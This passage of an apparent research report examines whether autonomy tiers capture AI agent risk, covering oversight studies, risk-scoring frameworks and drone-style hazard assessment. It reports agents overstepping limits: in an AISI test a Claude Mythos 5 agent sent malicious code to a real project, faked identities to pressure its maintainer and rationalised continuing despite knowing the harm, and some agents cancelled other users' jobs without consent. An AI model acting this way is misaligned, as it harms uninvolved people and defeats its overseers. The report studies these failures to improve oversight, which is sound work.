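| Queue for merging code before a deadline | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar, with patient details spread over several calls | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% |

In a fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group orders and bookings. Across the models tested, a single agent honoured one user's particular request about twice as often as separate agents did.

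The reasons varied. As teams sharing the job budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. OpenAI's models and Qwen cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, while Opus 5 never did. Among the personal assistants, the agent that placed the order had usually been sent the request, but in a third to a half of cases it ordered without reading it first.

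Simple changes to the environment or the instructions recovered much of the loss. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed bookings with a block that stopped an agent from checking out while it had unread messages. Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% of reruns without the block. In the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised the success rate of separate Opus 5 agents from 71% to 95% across all scenarios, above the 84% for one agent serving everyone.

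Most of these failures would waste money or annoy somebody, although a missed urgent appointment could injure a patient. They are therefore better evidence of how often errors happen than of the worst plausible harm. They also show that an agent can serve its own user reasonably well and still contribute to a bad result for the group. An assessor who examined each agent separately would miss that result.

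### The July 2026 incident

Capability, access and environment all contributed to an incident during one of AISI's tests. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges by having seven models try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The agents worked alone. AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards.

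On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It had also created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, and tried to trick people and their AI coding tools into running it. AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour.

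AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. AISI found no real-world harm from these actions.

Internet access made the attack possible, since an agent confined to the simulated network could not have reached the project. But access doesn't fully explain the incident, because GPT-5.6 Sol had it too and almost always stayed within the test. The difficulty of the task also pushed the agents towards other routes, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to solve as intended. In other runs, agents went beyond the test even though they had the instructions they needed. AISI had not told them to stay off the open internet or to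 leave real people alone, because this had not previously seemed necessary.

Two people who were not supervising the agent limited the damage. A reviewer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. A less careful project might have accepted the code from an agent with the same autonomy, capability and access.

The environment also changed during the test. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. Runs that AISI had meant to be separate could therefore influence each other through the internet.

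#### What the replays found

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in simulation. They started from the progress summary the agent was working from just before it submitted the malicious code. They then added as many as 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, and let the agent continue with simulated responses and no internet connection.

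Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even when the summary contained all 16 statements. Yet once the summary contained about four of them, the model usually said the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person when the researchers asked it directly. A section explicitly telling it not to attack reduced attacks to 3 of 25 samples.

Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for treating the maintainer as part of the simulation. It often cited as evidence a file that many human programmers keep for their AI coding assistants. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found favoured continuing the task, and they suspect that training rewarded the model for reasoning its way to task completion.

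To see how common the behaviour was, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 other simulated security challenges. They measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
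| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Capability offers a partial explanation. The rate rose with each newer OpenAI model, from 0% to 7% to 32%. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 held back, they mainly cited practical obstacles that a more capable model might overcome, such as being unable to create an account. The other models mainly cited harm or the limits of the task.

Mythos 5.1 attacked far less often than Mythos 5, though it is probably no less capable. What a model tends to do, often called its propensity, is separate from what it can do. AISI (2026) describes the underlying problem as one of alignment, meaning whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects its limits. In the harm model, propensity affects how often an agent takes a harmful action, while capability has more influence on how much damage that action does.

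These rates may not predict how the models would behave outside a test. The newer Anthropic models were more likely to recognise that the researchers were testing their alignment, which may be why they behaved better. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included a statement that the responses it received were fabricated, so it might act differently on the real internet. Opus 4.8 ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs, and longer runs might have produced more attacks.

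### What could a five-level scale register?

On Feng and colleagues' scale, most of these agents would be at Level 5, where a person only reads the logs. They would stay at that level if the company replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6.2 Astra, gave them a live database instead of a test copy, or let outsiders write in the calendar they read. An autonomy certificate renewed after any of these changes could still show Level 5.

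Some methods of assigning levels would capture part of the difference. If testers ran Feng and colleagues' assisted evaluation on Zero Energy, both Astra models would reach Level 5 because they succeed alone, and GPT-5.6 Sol would get a lower level. The levels would then reflect capability, even though all three models worked without supervision. Mitchell and colleagues' scale would capture whether an agent may run its own code, but not whether that code could reach Lemkin's live database.

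The scale could also be misleading for agent teams. Feng and colleagues allow an agent's user to be another AI, so the manager of the eight coders on the sepsis task could count as their user. The coders would then rank as less autonomous than the agent that worked alone, even though the teams missed more patients.

An enforced approval step, which would change an agent's rating on a five-level scale, might have saved Lemkin's database and could have stopped the malicious code before it left AISI's systems. AISI could not add one because its test was meant to find out what the agents could do alone. Instead, it chose to restrict internet access, monitor runs as they happen and check that each task has a solution. Those changes should make a repeat much less likely, even though the agents will still be at Level 5.

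## In deployed agents, does more autonomy go with more risk?

The most direct evidence about agents in use comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made by agents that customers had built on its models through its public API. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending an email. Anthropic's model Claude scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 meant no consequences if the action went wrong, and 10 meant it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score meant the agent seemed to be following explicit human instructions, and a high one meant it was operating independently.

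Anthropic then grouped similar actions into clusters and averaged the scores in each. It published ten examples from the extremes:

| Cluster of similar actions | Average risk | Average autonomy | Chosen for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planting backdoors that steal access keys, disguised as normal development | 6.0 | 8.0 | High risk |
| Moving sodium metal and reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 | High risk |
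| Retrieving and displaying patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 | High risk |
| Responding to fires and giving fire safety information | 3.6 | 5.2 | High risk |
| Deploying bug fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 | High risk |
| Testing security by gaining privileges and stealing credentials | 3.3 | 8.3 | High autonomy |
| Checking that systems are running properly | 1.1 | 8.0 | High autonomy |
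| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 | High autonomy |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 | High autonomy |
| Watching email and alerting staff to urgent messages | 1.7 | 7.5 | High autonomy |

The two office agents in the invented example have close counterparts here. Sending meeting reminders scores 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk. Deploying fixes to live applications, which resembles changing a live database, scores 4.8 for autonomy and 3.6 for risk. Again, the more autonomous task is less risky.

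The five high-autonomy clusters have average risk scores from 1.1 to 3.3, while the five high-risk clusters have autonomy scores from 2.9 to 8.0. The backdoor cluster is the main exception to the pattern, since it is the riskiest in the table and among the most autonomous. Anthropic believes many such cases are security evaluations rather than real thefts. Without the two security clusters, every remaining high-risk cluster is less autonomous than every remaining high-autonomy one.

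Anthropic also plotted all the clusters by risk and autonomy. Most were low-risk, while their autonomy varied more widely. The region where both scores were high was "sparsely populated but not empty".

### What the scores leave open

If risk and autonomy were unrelated, the riskiest clusters would have ordinary autonomy and the most autonomous ones would have ordinary risk, so a table of extremes would look much like this one. To judge whether a risk score of 1.7 is low for a highly autonomous agent, a reader needs the average risk of less autonomous agents. The article gives neither that average nor a correlation between the two scores.

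The nearly empty region of the plot is ambiguous for a similar reason. If 5% of clusters were high-risk, 30% were highly autonomous, and the two traits were unrelated, only 1.5% of clusters would be both.

Scoring each call separately also hides harm that builds up over several steps. Suppose the database agent deletes a backup in one call and overwrites the live table in the next. Each call alone might look recoverable because another copy of the data exists, but together they destroy the data. Sampling by call gives more weight to agents that take many steps. Software engineering made up nearly half of the sample.

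Anthropic treats the scores as suitable only for comparing actions, since it gave Claude no rigid criteria for each level. Even these comparisons seem to understate differences in risk. Trading cryptocurrency scores only half a point higher than sending reminders, although a bad trade can do far more harm than a reminder with the wrong room number. Some of the trades may have been simulated, and Anthropic can't tell which. Its staff couldn't read the underlying data because of privacy rules, so they checked Claude's classifications against internal data where they could.

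The sample covers one provider's customers from late 2025 to early 2026, before any model had completed even AISI's small company network. Anthropic left out clusters with too few calls or customers, so rare and dangerous uses could be missing. It also couldn't see whether a customer's staff reviewed an agent's work later.

There can be a lot of serious harm even when average risk is low. Only 0.8% of the calls in this sample seemed irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions.

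### Is a human in the loop a working check?

Claude classified 73% of the calls as having a human in the loop in some way. People had some part in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of calls on complex ones, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws. When Anthropic checked by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it classified a call as having no human involved, but it sometimes identified a human who wasn't there, so the real percentages are probably lower.

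This counts against the idea that people supervise most closely where the stakes are highest, but it doesn't refute it, because complex tasks aren't necessarily risky. For example, a compiler is hard to write, but a bug in an unreleased one harms nobody.

Anthropic has more detailed data on Claude Code, which asks for approval of each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to fully automatic approval in roughly 20% of them. Among users with about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.)

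Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each step, watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible for software, which people can test before they release it. But users supplied missing technical context or corrected something in only 32% of interruptions, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. The rise in interruptions therefore doesn't show that people catch more harmful errors.

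#### How often people approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users who still receive Claude Code's approval prompts accept 93% of them, and warns that people stop paying close attention. But a high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness. If the office database agent proposes 200 changes and four are bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of them.

People's accounts of their own habits are more worrying. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of permission prompts, only 3 of 16 participants said they read the prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) admitted to approving requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something.

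Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for signs of declining attention in 11,429 reviews of agents' code on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review software. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed agents' work at least ten times. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews requesting changes halved, from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on the code fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of their reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

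Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than justified trust does, because reviewers with good reason to trust an agent would still inspect its code just as closely. But fewer comments may not mean less careful reading, since better code would also give reviewers fewer faults to report. They had no measure of code quality over time, and they concede that rising approval would be rational if quality had improved.

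#### How often people catch mistakes

Experiments can separate justified approval from carelessness, because the researchers know which outputs are wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete short Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks missed. The instructions warned participants that code could pass these checks and still be wrong.

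Participants fixed only 28 of 71 such defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers 57%, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. That is a reason for caution about the experienced Claude Code users who stop approving each step.

Vigilance may also fade quickly. In some tasks the checks failed visibly and a comment pointed to the fault. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, but the gap remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty. If the effect is general, reviewers will be less alert when an agent is more reliable, because its failures will be further apart.

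Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, observed 12 employees of a large technology company as they supervised an agent that uses a web browser. The participants could edit its plan or take over the browser, and the agent needed approval before irreversible actions. The final result was still often wrong:

| Task | Attempts with a wrong result |
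|---|---|
| Add a pizza to an online shopping cart | 1 of 9 |
| Collect all the tuna appetisers from a recipe website | 5 of 10 |
| Compare the cost of annual and daily aquarium tickets | 10 of 12 |

In the failed pizza order, the agent's log listed three items in the cart, but the cart contained two, and the participant believed the log. This is the independence problem from layer of protection analysis, since the person was checking the agent's work against the agent's own account. In a later experiment, a redesigned display helped people find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right.

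Both studies used tasks chosen to produce errors, so their results don't show how often agents fail in ordinary use. The stakes were also low, and an experienced engineer reviewing a live database might take more care. Reviewers may catch far more mistakes when they are obvious, such as a command to delete everything. But the measured catch rates are far below the 80% and 95% used in the earlier worked examples. A reviewer who catches 39% of errors reduces expected harm by a factor of only about 1.7, compared with five for one who catches 80%. With the same invented variation in the other factors, whether an agent had such a reviewer would explain about 0.3% of the variation in log harm instead of about 3%.

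Approval that is only a formality also puts agents in too low a tier, as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out.

### What incident reports add

Incident data could show whether agents cause more harm when nobody approves their actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm and the rest demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. Automatic approval contributed to the problem in 80 reports (28%). In 31 reports, the approval prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action. A few reports involved both.

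The 80 reports can't show that automatic approval increases risk, because Zhong and colleagues had no comparison group of sessions in which nothing went wrong. Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% to 40% of sessions, depending on their experience. If that range were typical of all 13 products in the reports, one would expect roughly 28% even if automatic approval made no difference. This comparison is very rough, because some reports may not mention the setting and an agent that never waits for approval may do more work per session.

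The 31 reports of uninformative prompts are more useful for judging tiers. These agents had an approval step, so they would count as supervised, but the user couldn't tell what the command would do.

Zhong and colleagues also recorded whether users could recover from the damage. Among the incidents and demonstrated attacks where this was known, 40% caused permanent loss, whereas 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's sample were irreversible. The two figures don't conflict, because people are more likely to report serious losses, but averages over ordinary tool calls are a poor guide to the worst plausible harm.

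### The AI Agent Index

Comparing whole products avoids the problem of scoring single actions. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 widely used agents from public information and correspondence with developers. They rated autonomy on Feng and colleagues' five levels and recorded whether each agent had known incidents or reported security concerns. Grouping the eight agents that did by type gives the following:

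| Type of agent | Number | Typical autonomy level | With known incidents or concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | 1 to 3 | 3 (25%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | 4 to 5 | 2 (40%) |
| Business workflow agents | 13 | 3 to 5 once deployed | 3 (23%) |

Browser agents have the highest autonomy and the largest share of reported problems, as we would expect if more autonomy meant more risk. But with one fewer reported problem, their share would have been the smallest. Browser agents also read web pages written by strangers, and researchers had documented prompt injection weaknesses in two of the five. Their environment may therefore explain the difference just as well as their autonomy does.

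Workflow agents have the smallest share of known problems despite their high autonomy. That could be because they are safer or because their developers disclose less. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 66% of the safety fields they checked for workflow agents, compared with 44% for chat assistants. The Index also includes only agents that can reach at least Level 2, so it has no data on less autonomous ones.

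Agents at the same autonomy level can pose different risks. Perplexity's Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, and HubSpot's Breeze, which automates business tasks, can both operate at Level 5. Comet acts on the open web, and security researchers found that malicious pages could give it commands. Breeze mostly works with a company's internal databases and tools, which limits its effect on outsiders. ChatGPT Agent doesn't fit a single tier, because it ranges from Level 2 to Level 4 depending on the task.

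### The ordering and spread tests

This evidence does not show that autonomy tiers pass the ordering test. Anthropic's examples suggest that more autonomous work is less risky, while the Index weakly supports the opposite. Neither source compares randomly drawn agents, as the test requires. Anthropic could approximate that comparison by drawing pairs of clusters at different levels of autonomy and using the scores it already has.

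The spread test is more clearly unfavourable to autonomy-based tiers. Anthropic describes restaurant bookings as typical of autonomy scores between 3 and 4. Displaying medical records falls in the same range, and moving reactive chemicals is just below it. Routine system checks and the backdoor cluster both have an autonomy score of 8.0, near the top of the scale, but their risk scores are 1.1 and 6.0 respectively.

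Even without the security clusters, which a defender of tiers could exclude as probable tests, the high-autonomy group includes both cryptocurrency trading and meeting reminders. Few regulators would want the same duties for both. The four remaining clusters have similar risk scores, from 1.1 to 2.2, but averaging hides differences between the calls within each cluster. A logarithmic measure of harm would probably show much more variation than these scores do.

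### Do people already ration autonomy sensibly?

Highly autonomous agents may pose little risk because people are careful about where they allow autonomy. People let agents send reminders freely but keep closer control over tasks involving chemicals and medical records, which is the selection effect in the 200-agent example. If so, Anthropic's reassuring figures result from human supervision and are not evidence that autonomy is harmless.

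Some of the evidence supports this. Staufer and colleagues found that four browser agents ask for approval only at high-risk steps, such as logging in and paying. At Anthropic, employees intervened in Claude Code's work 3.3 times per session in December 2025, down from 5.4 in August. Over the same months, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, so they seem to have given it more freedom as they came to trust it.

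Other findings fit less well. People are less involved in complex tasks, and many admit to approving prompts just to get rid of them. Convenience would also produce a lot of autonomy in low-risk work, because reminders and system checks are easy to automate and tedious to supervise. If convenience is the reason, people may be no more careful with dangerous work that is equally tedious to supervise.

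*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability. If companies follow this advice, the top autonomy tier will tend to contain agents with good records, which should make it safer. But a good record of sending meeting reminders is little evidence of how an agent would handle payments, so the advice works only if the record comes from tasks similar to those the agent will do with less approval.

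The present pattern may not last. Anthropic expects agents that combine high risk with high autonomy to become more common as use spreads from software into fields with higher stakes. The AI Agent Index website reports that autonomy levels are rising as companies release agents faster. Mistakes are also harder to catch in fields such as medicine and law, where checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it.

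A fairly small shift could reverse the ranking of the tiers. In the 200-agent example, moving about seven more high-stakes agents into the high-autonomy tier was enough to make that tier more harmful on average. So tiers that rank agents badly now could rank them reasonably well later, only because companies had become less careful about which agents they gave high autonomy.

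## What could replace or repair autonomy tiers, and at what cost?

A regulator can't control how carefully companies decide which agents to run unsupervised, so more dependable tiers would have to measure something besides autonomy. The obvious additions are what an agent can access and whether anyone can undo its actions.

### Scoring more factors

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores agents from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on twelve dimensions, including autonomy. Others include what actions an agent may take, how many systems it can reach, how many people a failure would affect, how much the agent remembers, how sensitive its data is and whether its actions are reversible. The assessor also chooses one of Feng and colleagues' five autonomy levels.

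A 3 on any dimension makes the agent high-risk, and so does autonomy Level 5. Any other agent is medium-risk if it has at least one 2, and low-risk only if it scores 1 on everything. Liu and colleagues argue that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one. They also calculate an average score to help separate medium from low, but it never affects the result, because an agent with any 2 is already medium-risk and an agent with all 1s always averages 1.

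They apply the method to seven typical agents:

| Example | Autonomy level | Average score | Dimensions scored 3 | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous agent | 5 | 2.33 | Autonomy, build-up of errors, memory, data sensitivity | High |
| Tool-using agent | 3 | 2.08 | System reach, routes by which data can leave | High |
| Physical agent, such as a driverless car | 5 | 1.92 | Autonomy, permitted actions, people affected, reversibility | High |
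| Decision-support tool | 1 to 2 | 1.42 | Data sensitivity | High |
| Transaction agent | 3 | 1.25 | None | Medium |
| Knowledge assistant | 1 to 2 | 1.17 | None | Medium |
| Code autocomplete | 1 | 1.17 | None | Medium |

The decision-support tool only advises people, yet it ranks above a transaction agent with more autonomy. That ranking could be right, since the tool may handle medical or financial records. But the transaction agent's score is doubtful. Liu and colleagues define transaction agents as able to execute financial or commercial actions, but they give this agent a 1 for permitted actions, which means "read-only or advisory" in their rubric. A 3 means "full transaction execution authority". The agent would be high-risk under that wording, and five of the seven examples would then be in the top tier.

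None of the examples is low-risk. A low-risk agent would have to keep no memory, even within a session, and handle only public or non-sensitive data. Code autocomplete only offers suggestions that a programmer can ignore, but it is medium-risk because it remembers the session and may handle confidential code.

A highest-score rule with many dimensions tends to fill the top tier. If an agent had a 10% chance of a 3 on each dimension, independently of the others, its chance of being high-risk would be

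$$1 - 0.9^{12} \approx 72\%.$$

An agent that reaches many systems often handles sensitive data too, so real scores are correlated and the crowding should be less severe than this.

ARC corrects only one of the two errors in autonomy tiers. It can identify a dangerous agent that has little autonomy, but it still puts every Level 5 agent in the top tier, including the unattended agent that can only use a calculator.

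#### Adding and multiplying scores

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a weighted score for agents at financial institutions:

$$R = 0.6\,(I \times A) + 0.4\,T .$$

Here $I$ is the agent's potential impact from 1 to 10, $A$ is its autonomy from 1 to 5, and $T$ is a score for its tools. Each tool that reads internal data adds 0.5 to $T$, and each tool with irreversible effects, such as a wire transfer, adds 5. An agent goes in the highest tier if $R$ is at least 28.5, in the middle tier if $R$ is at least 15.2 but below 28.5, and in the lowest tier otherwise.

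Narayanan and Nagaraj cap the tool term $T$ at 20 so that a long list of harmless tools can't push an agent into a higher tier. Their simulated inventory of 17 agents includes a document indexer with 60 read-only tools. Adding its tool scores to its impact and autonomy would give 32, close to the top of the inventory, but the capped formula gives 9.2. A drawback is that under the cap, 40 read-only tools count as much as four that can send money.

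The formula is also very generous to supervised agents. If a person approves every action, $A$ is 1, and the highest possible score is

$$0.6 \times 10 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 20 = 14 .$$

A fully supervised agent is always in the lowest tier, whatever it could do. Agents in that tier need only checks on their outputs, while those in the highest tier also need tests for prompt injection. A payments agent could therefore skip the prompt injection tests because a person approves its actions. That person may miss problems, as the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment did when they fixed only 39% of hidden defects.

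The Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) multiplies four scores instead: how critical the system is, its autonomy, its permissions and how far damage could spread. This is closer to the harm model, which also multiplies its factors.

Applying all three methods to the office agents shows how much the choice of method matters. The scores below involve some judgement. For the weighted score, the reminder agent has an impact of 2 and the database agent has an impact of 8. Each agent has one tool that reads internal data and one whose effects can't be undone.

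| Method | Unattended reminder agent | Supervised database agent | Database agent without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score (Liu and colleagues) | High | High | High |
| Weighted score (Narayanan and Nagaraj) | 8.2, lowest tier | 7.0, lowest tier | 26.2, middle tier |
| Product (Cloud Security Alliance) | 3 | 27 | 81 |

Only the product clearly separates the three cases and puts them in the right order. The highest-score rule rates them all the same, and the weighted score puts the supervised database agent just below the reminder agent.

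The product of the factor scores has its own problems. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a five-point scale for each factor but gives a table with three points. It scores an agent that can change access policies in a live system at 3, 2, 3 and 3 and reports the product as 48 instead of 54. It describes its low, medium and high tiers through examples but gives no cut-offs, so two companies could put a score of 27 in different tiers. One low-risk example is a tightly sandboxed agent that sorts a person's inbox and drafts replies. Such an agent reads private messages and text from strangers, so its risk depends heavily on whether the sandbox prevents it from sending anything.

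The factors also overlap. The score for the spread of damage already depends on the agent's permissions and autonomy, and the autonomy score rises when an agent can use tools across several systems. Multiplying the scores therefore counts some facts twice.

### Setting authority for each action

An agent may read a table in one step and delete it in the next, and a single score for the agent can't distinguish the two. *AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) assesses individual actions instead. A language model scores each action on dimensions such as consent, privacy and reversibility, and the software combines the scores into a weighted average from 0 to 100. In the paper's sample settings, an action that scores below 30 goes ahead automatically, one from 30 to 60 needs some precaution, and one above 60 goes to a person.

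In their example, a web agent is about to submit a sign-up form with personal data on an untrusted website. The action scores 58, so the agent pauses, asks the user to confirm the email address and verifies the user's identity before submitting the form. This is the only case they work through, and they don't measure how many harmful actions the method prevents.

An average risk score can hide a high risk on one dimension. If an action scores 10 on four equally weighted dimensions and 100 on the fifth, its average is 28, which is low enough for automatic approval. Satta Chiris and Mishra therefore also measure how concentrated the risk is. This action would score 72 out of 100 on that measure, and they recommend a targeted review in such cases. A company would have to make sure that a high concentration score overrides automatic approval.

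The software also learns from previous decisions. If a user keeps approving sign-ups, later low-risk ones can go ahead without a prompt. That saves time when the approvals are careful, but a user who clicks "approve" without reading would also train the software to skip the prompts.

Companies can also set authority in advance, without a model to score each action. Dayos did this for its IT requests. Rules for the office database agent might look like this:

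| Action | Authority |
|---|---|
| Read order records | The agent acts alone |
| Correct one order | The agent acts alone, up to a daily limit |
| Change many orders at once or restructure a table | The engineer approves |
| Delete a table or a backup | The system refuses |

If only 50 of the agent's 1,000 yearly changes need approval, the engineer can concentrate on those 50, and at $20 per review the yearly cost falls from $20,000 to $1,000. The saving is worthwhile only if those 50 changes account for most of the potential damage.

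#### Enforcement and logging

Something other than the agent has to enforce these rules, because an agent may ignore an instruction, as Replit's did. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends narrow permissions, extra approval for sensitive actions, limits on how fast an agent can act and automatic cut-offs when something goes wrong. It also recommends commands in a fixed format. A simple program can block a separate "delete table" command, but it could miss the same deletion in hundreds of lines of code written by the agent. Per-action authority therefore suits an agent that pays invoices better than one that writes and runs programs.

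Rules for single actions also miss harmful sequences. An agent separately permitted to export customer records and to email suppliers could send a supplier the customer list. Detecting such sequences requires detailed logs. Narayanan and Nagaraj want a record of each run that includes the agent's written reasoning, the tools it used, what those tools returned and what it did. They want any change to the log to be detectable, and they want risk staff to be able to read it without going through the department that runs the agent. They suggest keeping it for as long as the institution keeps its other model records, typically seven years. At 100,000 emails a year, the reminder agent would accumulate 700,000 records in that time, although its expected harm is only $5,000 a year. The database agent's log would contain copies of order and invoice data, which the company would also have to protect.

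A regulator can't tell from rules for actions which companies to inspect. One solution is to classify each agent by the most harmful thing it can do without approval. For the database agent in the table, that would be correcting orders up to the daily limit, if the controls work.

### Starting from the hazard

Drone regulation shows how to assign a level without starting from autonomy. In the European Union, flights that are too risky for the basic rules but don't need full aircraft certification go through a Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). The EU's aviation safety agency (EASA) sets out the method in *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). The method aims for fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours, about the same risk that crewed aircraft pose to people below.

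The operator first describes the flight and then works out two risks:

- **Ground risk** depends on the drone's size and maximum speed and on how many people live below. Parachutes, restrictions on the flight and buildings that shelter people can lower it.
- **Air risk** depends on how likely the drone is to meet a crewed aircraft. It runs from class a, where such encounters are extremely unlikely, to class d, where they are most likely.

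A table combines the two into an assurance level from I to VI. Here is how it works for a drone up to three metres across that flies at no more than 35 metres per second in class b airspace, with nothing to reduce the ground risk:

| Area below | People per square km | Ground risk class | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed to outsiders | No uninvolved people | 1 | II |
| Small farms | Under 50 | 4 | III |
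| Suburb | Under 5,000 | 6 | V |
| City centre | Under 50,000 | 7 | VI |

The level determines how much evidence the operator must provide on 17 safety objectives, including maintenance, crew training and recovery from human error. An operator at level I must show compliance with eight of them, all at low robustness, while one at level VI must meet all 17 at high robustness.

The drone's autonomy isn't an input to this table. Human supervision counts only as a way to reduce a risk the operator has already identified. An observer who watches the ground can lower the ground risk by one class, usually about a tenfold reduction. A pilot who keeps the drone in sight can lower the air risk by one class, but never to class a. JARUS, the international group of aviation authorities that developed SORA, has a separate method for assessing the automation of particular functions (JARUS, 2023).

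SORA also covers places where the drone isn't supposed to go. The operator has to consider the population within about three minutes' flight of the planned area, with a minimum distance of 5 km. For the drone in the table, that is

$$35 \times 180 = 6{,}300 \text{ metres}.$$

A similar requirement for AI agents would have been useful before AISI's July 2026 test.

An agent version of SORA might replace population density with the number of people an agent's mistakes could affect, and air risk with the agent's exposure to untrusted content. Drone regulators have an easier job, though, because they can look up population density on a map and SORA considers only fatal injuries. It leaves out privacy, security and environmental damage, so its tables offer no way to score a payroll leak. SORA also requires the operator to describe a particular flight, whereas a company may not know what a general-purpose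 agent will be doing next week.

### What happened to other autonomy scales

Some engineers have given up on levels of autonomy altogether. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that the levels drew attention to the computer when designers should be thinking about how the computer and its operator work together. In a briefing, the board recommended that the Defense Department "abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy".

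The board proposed a framework with three parts, which ClearanceJobs (2012), a defence careers site, lists as cognitive echelon, mission timelines and human-machine trade spaces. This means designers should consider the scope of control at each level of command, how the work changes during a mission, and what they gain and lose by giving a task to a machine. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015) presented the same framework to industry, so the recommendation lasted at least a few years. The board's advice shows that an organisation with long experience of autonomy levels found them unhelpful even for their original purpose. It doesn't show that the levels are useless for regulation, because the board was trying to improve the design of military systems.

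Other organisations kept their autonomy levels but added other factors. In the 2000s, a working group led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology developed Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS), which rates a vehicle on its independence from people, the complexity of its mission and the difficulty of its environment. A robot that crosses a battlefield unaided therefore ranks above one that crosses an empty car park. But ALFUS measures how impressive a robot's performance is more than how dangerous the robot is, because a difficult environment may contain nobody to hurt.

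The International Maritime Organization (IMO) used four degrees of autonomy when it reviewed how its treaties would apply to autonomous ships. The two middle degrees both cover remotely controlled ships and differ only in whether seafarers are on board. The IMO recognised that one ship could operate at several degrees during a single voyage, which would make it hard to give the ship a fixed tier. Its goal-based code for autonomous ships specifies what functions such as navigation have to achieve.

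### Using autonomy to adjust severity

A regulator could keep the useful part of autonomy tiers by rating severity first and then adjusting the result for human supervision, much as the US military standard does for software. A simple version for AI agents might look like this, with invented thresholds:

| Worst loss the agent could plausibly cause before anyone stopped it | With a tested human check | With no check, or an untested one |
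|---|---|---|
| Minor: under $10,000 | 1 | 1 |
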